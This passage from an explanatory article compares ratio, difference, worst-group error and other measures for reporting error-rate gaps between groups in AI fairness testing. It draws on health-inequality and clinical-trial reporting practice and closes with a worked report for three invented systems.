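Harper and colleagues argue that anyone who uses only the ratio implicitly takes a "very strict egalitarian position", on which equality matters regardless of how well anyone is doing. They imagine prostate cancer death rates falling to 2.2 per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would be slightly worse than in 1990, although hardly anyone would still be dying of the disease. They don't favour one measure over another, but they think that also looking at the difference allows for other considerations, such as whether both groups gained.

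Asada's *On the Choice of Absolute or Relative Inequality Measures* (2010) replied that the choice isn't about whether equality matters in itself, and that someone who cares only about inequality within a single population can use either measure. Levelling down supports this objection, because making the better-served group worse off until the groups are equal closes the gap on both measures. Reporting the difference therefore doesn't show that a tester cares how well the system serves people. But Harper and colleagues still seem right that the choice depends on values, because the two measures give conflicting results in real cases and both are arithmetically correct.

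The two kinds of measure don't always conflict. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* compared 16 measures across 92 countries and found more agreement than disagreement overall.

In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued that researchers should use ratios to judge whether smoking causes a disease, and differences to judge its importance for public health. In a 1958 study of American men that Poole reprints, smokers died of lung cancer 10.7 times as often as non-smokers, and of coronary artery disease only 1.7 times as often. But smoking was associated with 94 extra deaths per 100,000 men a year from lung cancer and 363 from coronary disease.

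Poole accepts the second half of that rule and rejects the first. Cornfield's main argument was that another factor, such as a gene, could explain away a high ratio only if it was far more common among smokers. Poole shows that the same argument works for differences. He also suspects that the preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979. A low ratio can therefore hide a large harm when the outcome is common, and a small difference can hide an unequal burden when the outcome is rare.

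In fairness testing, the questions and their answers for the three invented systems are as follows:

| Question | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times as likely is an error for someone in the worst-served group? | Ratio | 10 | 1.2 | 2 |
| How many extra errors does the worst-served group suffer, per million people? | Difference | 9,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| How many errors does it suffer in total, per million people? | Worst-group error | 10,000 | 360,000 | 80,000 |

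A buyer choosing among the three systems mainly needs the last two rows, but an engineer who has already chosen A and wants to improve it has good reason to look at the first row. Under the bell-curve assumption, A had the widest underlying gap between its groups. A tenfold ratio is a reason to look for a cause, such as missing training data, before millions of people use the system.

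## What to report instead of a single ratio

A reader who knows each group's error rate and number of cases can work out the ratio, the difference and the uncertainty in both. Most of the recommended alternatives to a single ratio start from those figures. The others are for situations where the figures are hard to use, such as when a test covers dozens of small groups or software has to pick a system automatically.

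### Every group's rate, with counts and intervals

Fairlearn's guide adds each group's number of cases to its table of rates, to help users spot groups whose results may be mostly noise. *Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) lists the World Health Organization's (WHO) best practices, which include giving the figure for the whole population and each group's share of that population, and flagging results from small samples. If a report covers only the latest figures for a few health indicators, WHO thinks the group figures may be enough without a summary measure. In work on AI, *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas and colleagues, 2021), which covers the choices involved in planning a group-by-group evaluation, discusses reporting intervals instead of bare estimates.

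With two groups, this practice solves most of the problem. Readers who see 0.1% and 1.0% next to 30% and 36% will not think the second system is better. But the counts have to be of independent observations. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues reanalysed the 2020 speech recognition data from Koenecke's team. The data contain 4,282 audio snippets but only 105 speakers, and one person's snippets tend to have similar error rates. When they treated every snippet as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interact, so that the error rate for Black men, for example, is not just the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, the intervals became much wider and that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects of race and gender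 remained.

Having many groups is a bigger difficulty. Herlihy and colleagues also used hospital records of people with diabetes. Their test set of 5,000 patients had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups by race, age and gender, 8 had fewer than 10 patients. Testers usually drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other", which can hide harm to the people in them. Monnier and colleagues argue that even complete tables are difficult to interpret and compare, and don't suit automated workflows that need one score.

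Equal performance across groups is also an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately represent populations that differ because of real-world disparities, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows.

### The difference and the ratio together

The clearest rule comes from CONSORT, a checklist that many medical journals endorse for reports of randomised trials. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), recommends reporting each group's result, the estimated effect and its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, it recommends reporting both the absolute and the relative effect.

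*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the previous CONSORT checklist, explains why a report should give both the ratio and the difference. Relative effects carry over better to new settings, but alone they can lead people to overstate a treatment's effect when the outcome is rare. One of its model examples gives the number of deaths and patients in each group (2,459 of 13,415 and 2,333 of 13,356), followed by the ratio and the difference, each with an interval. A fairness report could use almost the same wording for each group's errors.

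WHO's best practices also call for both absolute and relative measures in any summary of inequality. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, guidance on health services for mothers and children, concludes that no single measure is best and recommends at least one of each kind. It tells researchers to explain the different interpretations when the two conflict. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* warns that readers may otherwise get a biased view of whether inequality is growing, and notes that many studies still rely only on relative measures.

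Work on AI is less definite. Barocas and colleagues point out that testers can report gaps in absolute or relative terms, and give the example of 0.01 and 0.1, which have a ratio of 10, the same as system A's. Herlihy and colleagues focus on estimating each group's rate accurately and leave open how best to communicate the results.

Even in medicine, most trial reports don't follow the rule of giving both an absolute and a relative measure. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did. One of them, *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, found 8% and suggested that journals either enforce the rule or relax it. It argues that the rate in each group plus either measure can fully describe the result.

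Anyone with both rates can subtract or divide, but many readers evidently don't. As the protocol notes, patients and doctors often judge the same treatment differently when they see absolute instead of relative figures. Printing one more number is an easy fix.

If a report gives both measures, a buyer still won't know which one to follow when they disagree, as they do for A, B and C. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* also points out that a simple difference or ratio doesn't account for group size.

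### Worst-group error

Fairlearn's guide recommends worst-group error when the goal is a minimum quality for everyone. This measure has no denominator that can approach zero, and a developer can't improve it by making the system worse for the best-served group.

The idea behind it is the minimax approach, which chooses the system whose worst-group error is lowest:

choose the system that minimises max(e₁, e₂, …, e_K),

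where e₁ to e_K are the error rates of the K groups. A developer can also train a model this way. One common method trains in rounds and, after each round, gives more weight to examples from whichever group has the highest error rate. Training stops when more weight no longer lowers the highest rate. Levelling up, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose it, instead accepts any system that meets the minimum standard.

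Minimax compares systems only by the error rate of their worst-served group, so a system can win under minimax while failing many more people overall. Suppose A's developer could switch to a version with an error rate of 0.9% for both groups. Under minimax, the new version is better, because 0.9% is lower than A's worst-group rate of 1.0%. But if A's worst-served group makes up a tenth of users, then out of every 10,000 users the new version fails one person fewer in that group and 72 more in the other, raising total failures from 19 to 90. A also ties under minimax with a levelled-down version that has a 1.0% error rate for both groups. The developer can break such ties by picking the system with the lowest error rate for the next-worst group, and so on.

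Some groups may have harder cases, such as noisier recordings. Their error rate then determines the score, and improvements for other groups can't change it.

Noise also pushes worst-group error upwards. In the example of ten equal groups with a true error rate of 0.5%, the worst-group error would typically be about 0.9%. In a group of 20 people, a single error gives a rate of 5%. Like any other estimate, worst-group error needs an interval and a count beside it.

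### A reference group chosen in advance

A max-to-min ratio uses the lowest error rate found in the test as its denominator, and that rate may belong to the luckiest group. Testers can avoid this by choosing a reference point before the test, as AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas allow. *Equity-Oriented Monitoring in the Context of Universal Health Coverage*, a paper on health statistics, lists the choice of reference point as one of the main decisions in measuring inequality, and gives the overall average and the best-performing group as options.

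In the example of ten equal groups, a reference group chosen in advance has about five errors on average, and the highest group has about nine. The typical ratio of the highest group to the reference group is about 1.8, compared with about 4.5 for the max-to-min ratio. A large reference group helps further because it has more errors.

The overall error rate is another possible reference. It can't get close to zero unless the worst-served group's rate does too. If that group makes up a share p of the cases, the overall rate is at least p × w, so

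w / overall rate ≤ 1/p.

If A's worst-served group makes up a tenth of cases, the overall error rate is 0.19%, and the ratio of that group's error rate to the overall rate is 5.3. With that share of cases, the ratio can't exceed 10. Halving the best-served group's error rate raises it to 6.9, whereas the max-to-min ratio doubles. The drawback is that the ratio depends on who is in the test. If the two groups are the same size, A's ratio is only 1.8. Two buyers with different customers would get different fairness scores for the same software, even though the two groups' error rates are the same.

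A named reference group can still have almost no errors. In the test of the UK police software, white people are an obvious reference group, and their error rate of 0.04% is why the ratios were so large. The reference group can also have a high error rate, which makes every comparison look reassuring. For example, Whisper small got 54% of words wrong for native Dutch adults. With many groups, dividing by the geometric mean, which NIST favours, reduces the influence of any one group.

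### A minimum number of errors before showing a ratio

Another safeguard is to print a ratio only when both groups have enough errors. WHO's flag for small samples is a mild version of this. The small-numbers exception in the US hiring guidelines is similar, as is the minimum count of 30 that Ferrara and colleagues set for their large-sample test.

How many errors are enough depends on how much uncertainty a reader should accept. When errors are rare, the standard error of the log ratio is roughly √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two error counts. The 95% interval then runs from the ratio divided by some factor to the ratio multiplied by it:

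| Errors in each group | Interval: ratio divided and multiplied by | Cases needed at an error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 20,000 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 100,000 |

With ten errors in each group, a measured ratio of 3 has an interval of about 1.2 to 7.2. That is already wide, so ten errors per group looks like a sensible minimum.

The rule hides ratios mainly for the most accurate systems. That is its purpose, but it can also hide real evidence of a gap between groups. If one group has no errors in 1,000 cases and the other has ten in 1,000, the true ratio is probably above 2. A report that withholds the ratio should still give the lower end of the ratio's interval.

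If the rule depends on the number of errors observed, it also selects the tests in which the best-served group had unusually many errors by chance. Suppose a tester runs A on 5,000 cases per group and shows a ratio only if both groups have at least ten errors. The best-served group averages five errors and reaches ten in only about 3% of tests. In those tests the ratio is typically 5 or less, although the true value is 10. A reader who collected the published ratios would conclude that A is much fairer than it is. Testers can prevent this by planning enough cases to expect the required number of errors, then reporting the ratio however many occur.

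### Adding a small constant to both rates

A tester can also add the same constant, c, to both error rates before dividing:

(w + c) / (b + c) = 1 + d/(b + c).

NIST considered adding a constant to the denominator alone, but then two groups with equal rates no longer score 1. Adding it to both rates avoids that. The ratio exists even if b is zero, and a tiny change in b no longer moves it much. The result depends heavily on c, though:

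| System | Ratio, no constant | c = 0.1% | c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1% and 1.0%) | 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 |
| B (30% and 36%) | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| C (4% and 8%) | 2 | 1.98 | 1.80 |

With a constant c of 0.1%, A still looks by far the least fair. With 1%, it is almost level with C. A scores better than C once c exceeds about 1.03%, and better than B once c exceeds about 5.2%. As c grows further, the ranking comes to match that of the absolute difference, because b + c becomes nearly the same for every system. Choosing c therefore means choosing a measure somewhere between the ratio and the difference.

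The right constant also depends on the application. A value of 0.1% would hide most gaps in false match rates. For the face recognition algorithm whose group rates ran from 0.001% to about 0.05%, the ratio would fall from 50 to 1.5. The adjusted ratio also no longer has a plain meaning, since A's value of 5.5 doesn't mean that people in its worst-served group are 5.5 times as likely to get an error as people in the other group.

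A constant makes most sense inside automatic tuning software, which may crash or behave erratically when b reaches zero. The developer should set it in advance to the error rate below which gaps stop mattering, and show how the results change at other values. In a report for human readers, it has little advantage over giving the two rates themselves.

### Borrowing information from other groups

A group of six people tells a tester almost nothing, but the tester may know a lot about similar groups. Statisticians use this to improve the estimate for the small group. The simplest version moves each group's measured rate towards the average of all groups:

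estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (Z − m),

where Z is the group's measured rate, n its number of cases, m the average across groups, τ² the variance of the true rates between groups, and σ² the variance of a single case. The fraction in brackets is the weight on the group's own data. It is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a tiny one.

Suppose the average error rate is 5% and the true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Three of the groups come out like this:

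| Cases | Errors | Measured rate | Weight on own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 0.17 | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.89 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0.89 | 7.7% |

The adjustment changes the best-served group from the one with no errors to the one with good evidence for a low error rate. It also changes the max-to-min ratio from undefined to 5.4.

Herlihy and colleagues go further with structured regression, which also uses the fact that some groups are more alike than others. It works in five steps:

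1. Calculate the ordinary rate for each group.
2. Estimate how noisy these rates are. The method bootstraps each group to get a variance for a single case, averages the results with more weight on larger groups, and divides by each group's size.
3. Describe each group with a list of features. In the diabetes data, 32 features identify the exact groups, and 10 more mark a single race, age band or gender. Another 7 describe the group's patients, such as their average number of earlier hospital visits.
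4. Fit a linear model that predicts the groups' rates from these features. Noisier rates count for less, and a penalty (the lasso) pushes the model to use as few features as it can.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. With no penalty, the method returns the ordinary rates. With a very strong penalty, every group gets the same average.

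The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80, but it can still differ from the estimates for those groups if the group's own data are strong enough.

To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from them. Structured regression and two simpler methods that pull rates towards an average were much more accurate than the ordinary rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to be best. Its intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Pulling estimates towards an average makes ordinary intervals too narrow, so Herlihy and colleagues used a special bootstrap.

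The method's estimates are more accurate on average but less accurate for the groups with extreme error rates. In the speech recognition data, it lowered the estimated error rate of Black men, who had the highest, and raised that of white women, who had the lowest. Fairness testers are looking for such extremes, and a small group that a system serves badly will look better served than it is. A report should therefore print the ordinary rates too.

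The method also suits near-zero error rates poorly. It assumes that a single case is equally noisy in every group, but the noise shrinks as the error rate approaches zero. For A, the pooled variance would be more than five times the true variance of the best-served group, so the method would pull that group's rate too far towards the average. A linear model can also produce negative estimates.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method. It assumes that each group's rate is a sum of random effects, for example one for everybody, one for sex, one for age and one for the exact combination. It estimates the size of each kind of effect from the data and adjusts each group's rate accordingly, with smaller adjustments for larger groups. Its main novelty is that it can use results from other organisations that have tested the same AI model on their own users.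 These organisations need to share only group averages, counts and an estimate of the noise, not personal data. Adding results from even one other organisation improved accuracy, and this version was the only method that was consistently more accurate than both the ordinary rates and a single overall average. *SureMap* also assumes equal noise, so it has the same weakness near zero.

Both methods improve the estimates of the groups' rates, but neither produces a disparity score. A tester who wants a disparity score that accounts for noise could use the double-corrected variance.

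### When someone needs a single number

For testers who need one score, Monnier and colleagues split the design of a meta-metric into three decisions.

The tester first decides what to compare. They can compare every pair of groups or compare each group with the average, using differences or ratios in either case. The tester then decides how to combine the gaps, for example by taking their sum, the square root of the sum of their squares, the largest gap, a weighted average of the gaps ranked by size, or the share of gaps above some threshold. Mutual information, which measures how much a person's group reveals about their result, replaces both decisions with a single calculation. An optional third decision is whether some gaps should count for more. Weighting by group size reduces noise but nearly ignores people in small groups, while weighting small groups more heavily protects them. A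 tester could also give extra weight to gaps between groups that differ in several attributes.

Each of their seven classifiers was the fairest under at least one meta-metric. A support vector machine was the fairest by mutual information and by the largest pairwise gap, but the most biased by every threshold measure. A decision tree did badly by the sum of the gaps, but was the fairest by the share of pairwise gaps above 0.2.

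They then drew 1,000 random sets of group results, ranked them with several meta-metrics, and measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations between pairs of meta-metrics ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. This means two meta-metrics disagreed about which of two sets was fairer in about 7% to 14% of cases with four groups and 11% to 26% with eight. Agreement generally kept falling up to 20 groups. Real systems don't produce random results, so the exact figures won't carry over, but each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and probably makes the choice of meta-metric matter more.

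Their guidelines start from the pattern of disparity that the tester most wants to avoid:

| Pattern | Suggested meta-metrics |
|---|---|
| One group far from all the others | Largest gap from the average, or share of pairwise gaps above a high threshold |
| Blocks of groups, equal within each block | Sum of gaps from the average, or share of those gaps above a low threshold |
| A gradual spread with no two groups equal | Sum of pairwise gaps, or share of pairwise gaps above a low threshold |

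They illustrate this with two datasets. For a tool that predicts reoffending, they worry most about one group facing a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, so they suggest reporting the share of pairwise gaps in false positive rates that exceed a high threshold. For income data, they worry about broad inequality, so they suggest reporting the sum of pairwise gaps.

The first suggestion, counting the pairs of groups whose gap exceeds a threshold, looks doubtful. If one group out of four is far from the rest, three of the six pairs have a large gap. If the groups form two blocks of two, four of the six pairs do. The count therefore makes the case with the isolated group look fairer, which is the opposite of what the tester wanted. It is also the same whether the isolated group is just past the threshold or far beyond it. The largest gap from the average works better. When the rates are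 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.6 with one isolated group and 0.4 with two blocks.

The guidelines also don't cover near-zero error rates or help a tester choose between differences and ratios. Every measure in the taxonomy only compares groups with each other, so whichever one a developer picks, tuning software needs a second condition, such as a limit on worst-group error.

### A completed report for A, B and C

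Suppose a tester names the groups in advance, runs each system on 1,000 cases per group, with one case per person, and decides to show a ratio only if both groups have at least ten errors. Suppose also that the worst-served group makes up a tenth of the buyer's users.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-served group: errors and rate (95% interval) | 1 of 1,000, 0.1% (0.02% to 0.56%) | 300 of 1,000, 30% (27.2% to 32.9%) | 40 of 1,000, 4% (3.0% to 5.4%) |
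| Worst-served group: errors and rate (95% interval) | 10 of 1,000, 1.0% (0.54% to 1.83%) | 360 of 1,000, 36% (33.1% to 39.0%) | 80 of 1,000, 8% (6.5% to 9.8%) |
| Overall error rate among the buyer's users | 0.19% | 30.6% | 4.4% |
| Difference, points (95% interval) | 0.9 (0.25 to 1.55) | 6 (1.9 to 10.1) | 4 (1.9 to 6.1) |
| Ratio (95% interval) | Too few errors; could be 1.3 to 78 | 1.2 (1.06 to 1.36) | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.9) |

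The table leaves out two of the practices. It adds no constant because the reader can see both rates, and it doesn't borrow from similar groups because, with only two groups, there are none.

A buyer choosing among the three should take A. The upper end of the interval for A's worst-served group (1.8%) is below the lower end of the interval for C's best-served group (3.0%). A's lead is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and the uncertainty about A's ratio doesn't affect the choice.

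Whether A is good enough to use depends on the application. If the buyer requires an error rate below 2% for every group, A passes. If the limit is 0.5%, none of the three passes. If the limit is 1.5%, the test is too small to tell whether A passes, and the buyer should ask for more cases from the worst-served group.

A's gap is probably real, since the interval for the difference excludes zero. The buyer could make the purchase conditional on a second test with 10,000 cases per group. If the rates held, there would be about 10 errors in one group and 100 in the other, and the interval for the ratio would narrow to about 5 to 19. The developer would then know whether to start looking for a cause, and the buyer would have a baseline for checking whether the next version lowers the worst-served group's 1.0% error rate.
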